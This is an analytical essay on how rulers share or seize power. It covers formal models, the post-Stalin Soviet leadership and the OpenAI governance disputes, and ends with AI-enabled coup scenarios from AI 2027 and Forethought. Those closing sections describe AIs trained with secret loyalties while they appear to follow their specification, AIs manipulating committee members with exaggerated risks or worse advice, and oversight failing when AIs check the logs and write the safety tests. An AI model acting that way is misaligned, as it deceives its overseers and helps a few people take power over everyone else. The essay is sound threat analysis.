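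The risk of removal by insiders falls the longer a leader has been in office. Svolik's theory predicts this, since some of the leaders who survive will have become established. But the same pattern would appear if some leaders were more secure than others from the start. Suppose half of all new dictators face a 30 per cent risk each year, the other half face 5 per cent, and these risks never change. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 per cent. After five years most of the vulnerable leaders have been removed, and the average among the rest is about 9.5 per cent, although no individual leader has become safer. Stalin's career shows that a leader can become established, but we can't tell from the falling average how often this happens.

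### Why regular meetings can help

Allies have a further problem when only the ruler knows how much there is to share. If he announces a bad year and pays them nothing, he may be telling the truth or stealing. Boix and Svolik point out that the allies can't tell which, so to deter theft they have to consider rebelling whenever he fails to pay. An honest ruler can therefore fall because of a bad harvest.

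A council, party or parliament with fixed rules of membership and procedure can reduce this danger by letting the allies see the accounts. Boix and Svolik assume for simplicity that such a body reveals everything, and ask how much a ruler must care about the future to keep his word. In a country where half of all years are bad, for example, a ruler might owe his allies 40 per cent of a good year's income and face a 30 per cent chance that a rebellion by unpaid allies would succeed. Without a council, he would keep the bargain only if he valued next year's income at least 93 per cent as much as this year's, compared with 82 per cent if there were a council.

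The council helps only while the allies can still rebel. If the ruler becomes strong enough to cut the chance of a successful rebellion to 10 per cent, the two thresholds rise to about 98 and 93 per cent. Even with a council, he is then as likely to cheat as he was without one before. As the chance falls towards zero, no ruler who values the present even slightly more than the future will keep the bargain, however good the accounts are.

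The Soviet Politburo, the party's main decision-making body, gives some support to this. Until the purges, its members discussed important decisions together and generally followed the rules on membership and agenda. Afterwards the rules stayed almost the same on paper, but Stalin made decisions with four to eight people he chose himself, often late at night, and nobody kept a record. Between 1950 and 1952, as his health failed and he was away from Moscow more often, his colleagues began to meet without him about 40 times a year, with agendas, committees and clear responsibilities. Boix and Svolik treat this as evidence that his excessive power had disabled the Politburo, since its procedures revived as soon as that power slipped.

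Mexico is the other case. It had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, and strongmen kept fighting over the office into the 1920s. After Álvaro Obregón was assassinated, no general was strong enough to take over easily. Plutarco Calles took advantage of this to found a national party in 1929, and he barred the top generals from running for president. About a quarter of the army revolted and lost. It was the last such revolt in Mexico, and from the 1930s presidents handed over power every six years. They had great influence over who succeeded them, but the party machinery kept them from building a permanent following of their own.

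Boix and Svolik also compared dictatorships across the world after 1950. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for an average of 8.47 years, compared with 6.06 years for those without one. Boix and Svolik estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about one-eighth, after allowing for national income, regime type and other differences. This probably overstates the effect, because dictators decide whether to keep a legislature, and one who already feels safe from his colleagues has less reason to close it. Boix and Svolik could not fully correct for this because they could not directly measure the balance of power inside each government.

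One of their indirect measures was a country's dependence on a single export. They expected rulers to share less power where this dependence was high, because a ruler who controls the export can pay subordinates to do the work of allies. In a given year, a dictator without a legislature had about a one in eight chance of creating one if the country's exports were varied, and a one in 28 chance if it had only one export. They found no significant link with oil in particular, so the result is not just about oil states. It matters for AI because a superintelligence that produced most of a country's income would be a very concentrated resource.

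### Allies who have fought together

Some ruling groups keep their bargain much better than others. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, used new data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels seldom broke down and had fewer coups than other dictatorships. They argue that during the war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real control over troops, or he loses battles. By the time they win, the leader and his commanders have long experience of how the other behaves, which makes a promise to keep sharing power more believable.

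Unlike many dictators, these leaders also appoint a separate minister of defence. The minister is usually a senior member of the rebellion, and the rebels' own army has replaced the old state's. Other rulers often keep the defence ministry for themselves, because someone with a share of power can use it to take the rest. Paine notes that in Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in central government launch coups more often, and succeed more often, than members of groups without them.

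Meng and Paine could observe only the rebels who won. Movements whose commanders distrusted each other may have lost their wars, in which case the winners were partly groups that would have shared power well anyway. Either way, the finding is more encouraging for a team that has built an AI together over many years than for governments that have just signed a treaty. The team's members know one another and may have given each other real control when they needed each other's work. But a rebel commander who becomes defence minister still has soldiers who would follow him, while an engineer may have no comparable force once the system runs without her.

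### Why three rulers may be safer than two

Allies can also restrain one another without a council or a shared history, because each fears being the next target. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*) models a group in which each member has a fixed amount of power. Any faction can expel the others if it has more power than they do. Those expelled get nothing, and the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel someone else later, which is the commitment problem again.

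With two members, the stronger expels the weaker and keeps everything, however small the difference in power. With three members whose powers are 3, 4 and 5, no one is expelled. Any two could expel the third, and both would gain at first. The member with 3, for example, has a quarter of the prize and would have three-eighths if it joined the member with 5 to expel the member with 4. But the member with 5 would then expel the member with 3. The weaker member of any pair can foresee this, so it refuses to take part.

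Suppose a fourth member with a power of 10 joins. It is stronger than any two of the others combined, so it would expel its partners from any group of three. The original three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to expel the newcomer even though it is the most powerful member, and they do so because they know they will be safe with one another afterwards.

When members have nearly equal power, the groups that last have 1, 3, 7, 15 members and so on, with each size being double the previous one plus one. A group of four is unstable because three members can expel the fourth and form a group that lasts. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. In a group of seven, a faction needs at least four members to expel the rest, but a faction of four, five or six would later shrink too, so nobody joins one.

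These results depend on how much power it takes to expel someone, and making expulsion harder can leave a partner less safe. Suppose a faction needs more than 60 per cent of the group's power instead of just over half. Two equal partners are now safe, because neither can expel the other. But if there are three equal partners, two of them hold 67 per cent, so they can expel the third and afterwards have nothing to fear from each other. Under the lower threshold, each would have had reason to fear being expelled next, and that fear protected the third partner.

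Acemoglu and colleagues concluded from their model that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. They left out much of what earlier bargaining models include by assuming that the stronger faction always wins, that fighting wastes nothing, and that everyone knows everyone's strength. Fearon showed that two nearly equal partners can still find a deal when each would lose heavily in a struggle, so a consortium of two governments isn't doomed just because it has two members.

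A trio's stability is also fragile. If the member with 5 grows to 8, it outweighs the other two and can expel both. A partner that runs the AI from day to day could grow this way. Stability also depends on each member looking one step beyond the immediate gain. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky and then became his next targets, which suggests that experienced politicians do not always look that far ahead, or that they cannot see how strong a colleague has become.

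### The Soviet leadership after Stalin

Acemoglu and colleagues compare the member with a power of 10 to Lavrentiy Beria, who headed Stalin's secret police for years. When they add Stalin as a fifth member with a power of 20, the group is stable. The other four have a combined power of 22, enough to remove Stalin, but the three weakest would then turn on Beria. Beria therefore has a reason to keep Stalin in place, and he loses that protection when Stalin dies.

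Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and Beria took charge of a combined ministry of police and security that had its own troops. The other leaders had worked with him for years and knew what he could do to them. Nikita Khrushchev, who was gaining control of the party organisation, persuaded several of them to act together. At a meeting on 26 June they denounced Beria, and army officers waiting nearby came in and arrested him. They shot him in December after a secret trial.

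The balance of power among the survivors was unstable. Khrushchev used his control of party appointments to build support, and in February 1955 he and his allies forced the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, to resign. In 1956 he denounced Stalin's crimes. By 1957 several colleagues suspected that he was preparing to remove them as well, and in June a majority of the Politburo (then called the Presidium) tried to depose him. Khrushchev insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could do that. Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, provided military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they took Khrushchev's side. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later.

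The arrest of Beria fits the model well, but the economists chose its illustrative numbers long after the event. Under the model, the three weaker members should also have been safe from one another once he was gone. They weren't, mainly because their powers changed. Svolik's account of a leader who grows stronger by filling posts describes 1953–57 better, except that the leader's colleagues noticed in time to try to remove him.

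The men who lost to Khrushchev in 1957 kept their lives. Vyacheslav Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, and Malenkov went to manage a power station. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, he retired with a pension. These outcomes give some support to Gill's argument in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders* (2023) that authoritarian rule is not always dog-eat-dog. A leader who can expect a pension if he is removed has less reason to strike first. But milder punishment also makes rebellion less risky for his allies, and in Boix and Svolik's formula, allies who risk less will rebel for a smaller offer. The leader then has more reason to treat them well, but also a greater chance of being overthrown.

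### Checks that an obedient AI would weaken

In both 1953 and 1957, the winners needed help from people outside the leadership who could have refused. In 1953 officers had to agree to arrest the head of the security ministry, and in 1957 pilots had to agree to fly. Dragu and Polborn (2013) observe that rulers in general have little physical capacity of their own and rely on administrators, soldiers and police to carry out their decisions. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, adds that soldiers can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to defend the ruler against a popular uprising.

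An AI that did the soldiers' work and obeyed whoever controlled it would do neither. Forethought warns that loyal AI systems could replace a ruler's helpers. In Boix and Svolik's model, this would increase the ruler's own share of power and reduce the number of allies he needs, so a challenger would have to win over a larger fraction of those who remain. In the earlier example, a ruler becomes almost impossible to overthrow once he holds 40 per cent of all power.

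Under shared control, people could still refuse to cooperate if the AI acted only with several partners' consent. A partner could withhold her approval, much as a general can keep his troops in barracks. But an army contains thousands of people who might refuse, while a committee may have five. A plotter in the Kremlin also had to persuade others to join him, whereas someone who steals two colleagues' passwords doesn't have to persuade anybody.

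Dictators have also had to choose between able subordinates and loyal ones. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence among the common ways dictators try to survive. This makes their governments worse at nearly everything, including finding plots. An obedient superintelligence would be both competent and loyal, so a ruler would no longer have to give up competence for security. If it were loyal to one partner without the others' knowledge, that partner would gain the same benefit.

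These checks weaken as less of the work needs people. Soldiers matter less if machines do the fighting, but people still run power stations and guard data centres. A faction would be most vulnerable if it acted against the others early, while it still needed many of these people. But it might fear that a rival would act first if it waited.

*Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler who sometimes gets an opportunity to raise her probability of winning a fight, up to a maximum set by factors such as military technology, geography and logistics. If the opposition expects her to become almost certain to win, it has a reason to fight early. The ruler could avoid this by promising restraint, but only if she fears punishment for breaking the promise, and the opposition has fewer chances to punish her as she gets stronger.

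Luo finds that sharing is impossible when the limit is either extremely high or extremely low. When it is extremely low, the opposition has too little at stake to make its threats to fight further power grabs believable. In between, the two sides can agree on a lower ceiling, which the ruler respects because the opposition would fight if she passed it. Dictators have mostly faced a limit well short of certainty because their soldiers might desert. A superintelligence under one faction's command could push the limit much closer to 1, beyond the range in which bargains have held.

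Even in the middle range, suspicion can ruin the bargain. If the opposition believes that the ruler will take all she can, it will fight at the first opportunity. If she expects it to fight, she has no reason to hold back, so both suspicions prove correct. Talking can clear up the misunderstanding, but Luo finds that it also makes the ruler's promise of restraint much harder to believe. A likely reason is that threats to end the peace are less credible when the two sides can always negotiate a return to it.

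Ageing also limits dictators. It gives allies a reason to wait instead of risking a rebellion, and in Stalin's last years it allowed his colleagues to rebuild their procedures. In Boix and Svolik's data, natural causes were the second most common way for leaders with legislatures to leave office. An AI could weaken this check even without keeping its ruler alive, by watching his colleagues while he was ill, continuing to enforce his orders, and handing control to the successor he chose. Companies and states don't age, so partners in a consortium could never count on outliving a rival. But a leader's death often starts a struggle, as Stalin's did in 1953, and arrangements that don't depend on one person's health would avoid that.

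Rumours are the hardest check to assess, because both sides use them. Colleagues learn from secretaries, drivers and junior officers that the leader is gathering power, and he learns from the same sort of people that they are plotting. If an AI did these jobs, far fewer humans would be in a position to leak, and the effect would depend on who could read the AI's records. If all the partners received the same complete log, they would have better information than the Politburo had, and would seldom need to treat an innocent act as a theft of power. But if only one partner could question the AI about the others, that partner would learn of a rebellion while they were still finding out whether anyone else would join.

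## OpenAI: disputes among founders and directors over who would control AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began with a plan for shared control. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that a foundation should own the first general AI and use it for the good of the world. When it was not obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The committee was never formed, and OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Within two years its founders were arguing over which of them would be in charge.

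Much of the evidence comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published in response to a lawsuit by Musk, and from others that came out in court. Each side chose the emails that helped its case, but the people who wrote them in 2017 were trying to reach a deal.

### What Musk asked for in 2017

Early in 2017 OpenAI's researchers concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. That summer Musk, Altman, the research chief Ilya Sutskever and the technology chief Greg Brockman agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. They then spent about six weeks negotiating over who would control the company.

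Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. On 13 September he proposed a board on which investors, mainly Musk, would appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders would elect three, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16. At 16 he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company to carry out the plan.

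The rules for adding directors made this promise weaker than it looked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With seven seats filled, Musk's four appointees would have had 57 per cent of the votes, and any two of them could have blocked a new director. His share could have fallen to a quarter only if his appointees let in nine more people. The other founders could also have blocked anyone they thought too close to him. If the two sides could not agree on an eighth director, the board might have stayed at seven, with Musk in control.

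In late August, Brockman and Sutskever had explained their position to Shivon Zilis, a go-between, who summarised it for Musk. They would accept him having near-full control at first if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. But they insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that power would be spread out after two or three years, so that no one person had absolute control of an AGI. They also wondered about a way to overrule him in extreme cases, if everyone else on a broad board disagreed. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

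The talks continued until 20 September, when Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But they said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship. All of them feared that the head of Google's DeepMind might create one.

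They also had doubts about Altman, who wanted to be chief executive too. They wrote that his reasons for wanting the job kept changing, and that they could not tell whether AGI was really what motivated him.

Musk answered nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. OpenAI later said that the founders had come close to accepting Musk's terms.

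### Why the founders could not agree

The dispute among OpenAI's founders was mainly a commitment problem. Both sides had described much the same sequence, in which Musk would run the company first and share power later. But Musk only predicted that he would share it, and the other founders wanted a guarantee. Control itself was easier to divide than the quarrel suggests, because the founders could split shares and board seats as finely as they liked.

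Musk had apparently told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that the company would be much more important than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Suppose their departure would have cut the project's value by half in 2017, but by only a twentieth once AGI was close. Musk would have conceded up to half the value to keep them at the start, but at most a twentieth later. Their threat to leave would then have done little to enforce a promise when they needed it to.

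A court could probably have helped, because a company's founding documents can set a date on which a shareholder's special voting rights end, and American judges enforce such terms. A term like that would have met most of the demand, so 2017 isn't a clear case of a promise that nobody could enforce. But Brockman and Sutskever were worried about a man who already had an AGI, and a court order might constrain him less. It's also unclear whether a better contract would have satisfied Musk. In a later reply to his court filings, OpenAI says he told the others that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before.

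The chief executive job was harder to share because only one person could hold it. In principle, the loser could have taken more equity or a later turn in the job. But whoever held the job first would have been in a stronger position when it was time to hand it over.

Musk was distrustful too, because OpenAI's researchers might build up the organisation with his money and then leave. He wrote that he would be a fool to provide "free funding for you to create a startup". Brockman and Sutskever accepted that they would have to guarantee they would stay. But in private notes that autumn, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the non-profit, because it would be a lie if they set up a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI set one up in March 2019, and says that it offered Musk shares, which he declined.

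The two sides also disagreed about how OpenAI would do without Musk. In January 2018 he wrote that it was on a path to certain failure against Google and proposed moving it into his car company, Tesla, with a billion-dollar budget. That December he put its chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%." Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions in donations, though Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Musk was right that OpenAI would need billions a year but wrong that it could not raise the money. These conflicting estimates of each side's strength made a deal harder to reach.

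Musk and the others also had little to lose by parting. Musk kept Tesla's AI team, the others kept OpenAI, and neither side gave up a working AGI because none existed. Even small differences could therefore be enough to split them. Musk left the board in February 2018.

### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

The company that OpenAI created in 2019 seemed to rule out control by one person. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could own shares, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the non-profit's mission. By 2023 Altman was chief executive, but he had only one of six votes on the board, and the other directors could dismiss him.

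On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to remove Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board and, as Fortune (2023) reported, made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Talks over the weekend about bringing Altman back failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch.

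Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and supplied its compute, then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might join Microsoft too unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed the letter.

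The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. The directors had lost the main dispute but won some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events.

The directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was never in doubt, but they couldn't make the staff stay, and without the staff they would have had model weights and few people to develop them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the people, compute, data and legal rights to continue the work. That made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could go to Microsoft together. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back,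 since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

It is uncertain how many of the signers would have left. Signing carried little risk, and refusing would have been awkward among colleagues. According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. If they had held to that position, the threat to leave would not have swayed them. They settled instead, which suggests that most of them preferred a working OpenAI under Altman to an empty one without him.

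The directors also had to choose between acting by surprise and building support first. Toner said in 2024 that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done all he could to stop the board before it voted. Sutskever, questioned under oath in 2025, said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly to Altman. People behave this way when they believe that whoever moves first will win. Khrushchev had found allies before he moved against Beria, but secrecy prevented the directors from doing the same. The directors gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice and told the staff very little even afterwards.

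The episode partly resembles the failed coups that Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied, after which dictators quickly became stronger. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman left the board within five days. He regained his own seat in March 2024, after the law firm investigating the events blamed a breakdown of trust and found that his conduct had not required his dismissal. According to UNB, Toner and McCauley raised concerns about his truthfulness again at the 2026 trial. But the new directors could still remove Altman, because they outnumbered him and had the same power to dismiss him as the old ones.

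Musk's 2017 remark was partly right, because in 2023 the ability to leave was still the strongest power OpenAI's employees had. But he had described it as a protection against whoever ran the company, and the employees used it to put the chief executive back in charge. If an AI had been doing their work, the directors could have ignored the letter. Altman could also have ignored the directors if the AI had taken orders from him.

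### A new structure and a long lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the non-profit with shares in the business but no control over it. Musk was already suing the company, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets, which the board refused. Twelve former employees then filed a brief in his case arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

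After talks with the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. In October it completed a new structure that gave the non-profit 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft 27 per cent. New investment has since reduced both stakes to about 23 per cent. The non-profit's control rests on its right to appoint the company's directors rather than on its shares. The attorneys general, who had legal powers over the restructuring, thus helped preserve an arrangement that the parties might otherwise have changed. But the same kind of authority had failed in 2023, when the directors had enough votes to remove Sam Altman but the staff could leave for Microsoft.

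Musk first sued in February 2024 and moved the case to a federal court that August. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI replied that he had agreed to a for-profit company in 2017, had asked only that the non-profit continue "in some form", and had left when he could not have control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble a competitor.

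The 2017 emails support OpenAI's claims that Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the top job, and that he had a for-profit company registered. But they don't establish what Altman had promised him in 2015, or whether the business OpenAI later built was the kind he had accepted. He might have agreed to a for-profit arm under his own control and still objected to one under Altman's. That would make him an inconsistent defender of the charity, but it wouldn't prove that the others had kept their word to him.

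At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had made such a promise, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). On 18 May, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that they answered only the questions about timing, so they never decided whether Altman had made the promise. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business. The verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the case.

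The law gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. He told the jury that his suspicions had grown in three phases, the last of which began around 2022. But The Ringer (2026) points out that his emails and tweets suggested he had felt betrayed years earlier. The allies in Svolik's model let small power grabs pass, and a partner who likewise waits until he is sure may act too late. Musk lost his legal remedy because he delayed, even though the courts were working well.

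Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. His appeal will be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said that substantial evidence supported this one (Fortune, 2026). A week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the trial, on claims that OpenAI had broken competition law, according to Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) still gave the May defeat as the result and reported that a separate competition suit by Musk's companies will go before a Texas jury in March 2027.

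### Losers who could start again

The people who lost at OpenAI could build another AI company. Musk started xAI in March 2023, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen its trade secrets, and xAI appealed in July.

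These conditions make OpenAI an uncertain guide to a struggle over a superintelligence. Working courts should make promises easier to trust, so it is discouraging that the founders could not agree even with them. But the founders also had less need to agree, because they had the chance to start again. Partners who expected the loser to be shut out for good might try much harder to compromise, or might be much quicker to strike first.

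Nobody at OpenAI had a superintelligence in 2017 or 2023, and nobody could have run the company alone. In 2017 the founders were arguing about a system they had only begun to plan. In 2023 the directors backed down within five days because they still needed several hundred people to come to work. A partner who already controlled a superintelligence would not have to back down for that reason.

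## A governing committee and a member who secretly takes control: AI 2027 and AI-enabled coups

Nobody has yet shared control of a superintelligence, so the most detailed accounts of a committee trying to do so are fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, might build a superintelligence. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain races against China with an AI that secretly has its own goals, and the AI kills everyone. In the other, called the slowdown ending, the company returns to a less capable model, its researchers learn how to make AIs do what people intend, and a committee takes command of the superintelligence that follows.

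In November 2027 the President uses emergency powers over industry to close the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' leaders agree not to sue in exchange for joining the merged project. The merger leads to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

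The AI puts a project leader's orders above an ordinary employee's, and the committee's formally approved orders above any single leader's. Changing the AI's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave, requires the full committee's consent. The specification also forbids the AI from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later AIs. Every member can read the logs of everyone else's dealings with the AI, so nobody should be able to get its help in a plot against the others.

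These rules protect the specification better than they protect the members. One member out of twenty can block a change to the specification, but ordinary orders apparently need only a vote. A majority could therefore try to use approved orders against a minority, and whether the AI obeyed would depend on the existing specification.

The members also discuss whose interests the AI should serve. They consider whether the specification should balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, or whether it should be a compromise that gives each committee member's views equal weight. They also ask whether they need safeguards against their own ambitions. They mostly postpone these questions, which may prevent conflict for a while, since nobody has yet lost a vote on them. But under a unanimity rule, delay leaves the existing specification in force,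 and any member it favours can block a change.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend this arrangement. They wrote the ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, and they think it depends on luck, "virtuous people winning power struggles", and optimistic assumptions about how well people will learn to set AIs' goals. Among other dangers, they warn that the committee could end democracy and would then probably be able to keep its power indefinitely. They would consider it progress if control passed to Congress, and perhaps from there to the public, because a larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders. The summary of AI 2027 calls the ending a committee takeover and warns that rulers with fully loyal AIs could ignore even their former allies.

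### Why nobody seizes control in the story

The story shows no struggle inside the committee, but according to an appendix, one most likely took place in 2028, out of public view. The committee would eventually have had to give up its power over the AI or use it against elected government, and the AI would have foreseen this. Some members may have purged others along the way. The main text therefore leaves out a likely struggle, and its calm is not a prediction that such committees stay peaceful.

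In the scenario, several people consider seizing control in late 2027, and each can justify it to themselves as self-defence. Company insiders think the President may order the AIs to be loyal to him, so they reason, "We have to act before he does." The President can reason the same way about an unelected chief executive, so both sides face Powell's first-strike problem.

A large committee may make the temptation worse. In the earlier example of two equal partners, a seizure was worthwhile if it had more than a 60 per cent chance of success. Twenty equal members would each hold only 5 per cent of the prize, and if a struggle still cost each side 10 per cent of it, the figure for them would be 15 per cent. A plotter has more people to defeat in the larger group, but also much less to lose. (A cautious member would want better odds than this, and one who expected to be executed for failing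 would want far better ones.)

In the story, some of the people who could act have scruples. Others worry that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AIs will betray them, and they don't want to deceive the researchers who are trying to save their lives. It would also be hard to hide a loyalty in the new AIs, because they reason in English that researchers can read.

Readable reasoning is probably the best of these protections, but it lasts only a few months. By February 2028 the company is using an AI called Safer-3. Humans can no longer follow its reasoning directly and rely on its predecessor to check it. When the first superintelligence arrives in April, AIs have written most of the tests meant to show that it is safe.

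The shared logs have a similar weakness. Safer-3 runs as 400,000 copies at 75 times human speed, doing as much thinking as 30 million people. Committee members can read only a tiny part of the logs, so they depend on AI assistants to read the rest. If those assistants come from the same system and that system secretly serves one member, they will report no problems. The logs also omit private conversations between members.

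A threat from outside restrains the members once. In March 2028 they argue over who may use the AI in the presidential election and settle on equal access for both major parties. Some believe in fairness, and others fear that a colleague will tell the press or Congress. But the appendix says Congress could do little against a united committee with all the AIs behind it. Congress would have real influence only if the committee had split, because then the AIs would not all be working for one side.

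### A chief executive who acts before the committee exists

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later wrote a version of the scenario called *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they want, that other people cannot reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power and acts when he sees an opening. The group admits that the first two assumptions are in tension, since it's hard to see how developers could be sure they had instilled the right goals if nobody can tell what an AI's goals are.

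Members of the team estimate a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AIs themselves do not take over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 40 per cent, the overall chance of such a dictatorship would be 1.2 to 12 per cent. The estimates would be higher if they included small groups as well as individuals. These estimates are personal guesses, and the tenfold gap between the lowest and highest shows how little evidence there is.

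In the story, the chief executive realizes in July 2027 that the government is about to take a much closer interest in his company. He has private access to an AI that refuses no requests and keeps no record of his conversations with it. In August he has it alter the training of the company's AIs so that they will serve him while appearing to follow the official specification. A few compliant employees give him the access he needs, believing that he is investigating spies. He decides to secure this power now and work out later whether to use it.

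The President then sets up an oversight committee, which takes away the chief executive's special access and makes company decisions by vote. A few members consider seizing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks, and they settle for what they believe is partial control. An observer would see the members getting along, so the absence of open conflict on a committee is weak evidence that its members share control.

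His timing fits Powell's commitment problem, because he expects to be weaker once the government steps in, and it cannot easily promise him a lasting place. The AI Futures Project cites the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after the government stopped needing him and he began to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. A government that announces an oversight committee months before it can enforce the committee's rules may therefore prompt the seizure it wants to prevent.

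A serious weakness of the plan is that the plotter cannot inspect the AI's goals any better than his rivals can. An AI that serves him and an AI that is using him would look the same until it was too late, and the authors hope this might deter people from trying. They also think a chief executive is less likely to succeed if making AIs safe proves hard enough to need a government-run slowdown, because officials would then be watching the company closely. This fits the difference between the two stories, since in *AI 2027*'s slowdown, outside researchers arrive before anyone has planted a lasting hidden loyalty.

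### Three ways to need fewer helpers

The chief executive's story draws heavily on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which lists three risk factors: AI workers loyal to one leader, AIs with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. All three reduce the number of people whose help a plotter needs to seize power. Suppose each person the plotter approaches has a 90 per cent chance of helping and keeping quiet, regardless of what the others do. A plot that needs 20 people then has about a 12 per cent chance of getting past recruitment, while one that needs three has about a 73 per cent chance.

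The other partners get the most warning when AI workers openly obey one leader, and officials may resign in protest. But the leader may have a respectable argument for each step. Forethought imagines military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and a foreign threat that leaves little time to decide. The leader needs people to approve and install the robots but hardly anyone afterwards. A coup could become more likely to succeed well before robots replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The warning also gives the other partners a reason to strike before the robots arrive.

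A secret loyalty gives the others almost no warning, since the AI appears to work for everybody. An AI that secretly serves one person can also build the same loyalty into its successors, so the plotter may need to plant the loyalty only once, long before an army starts checking the systems it buys. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are best placed to do this, because they could order AIs to do all the technical work and might need no human help. Their success depends on keeping the loyalty hidden until the AI has an important job. On a committee, the AI could meanwhile weaken the other members by giving them slightly worse advice.

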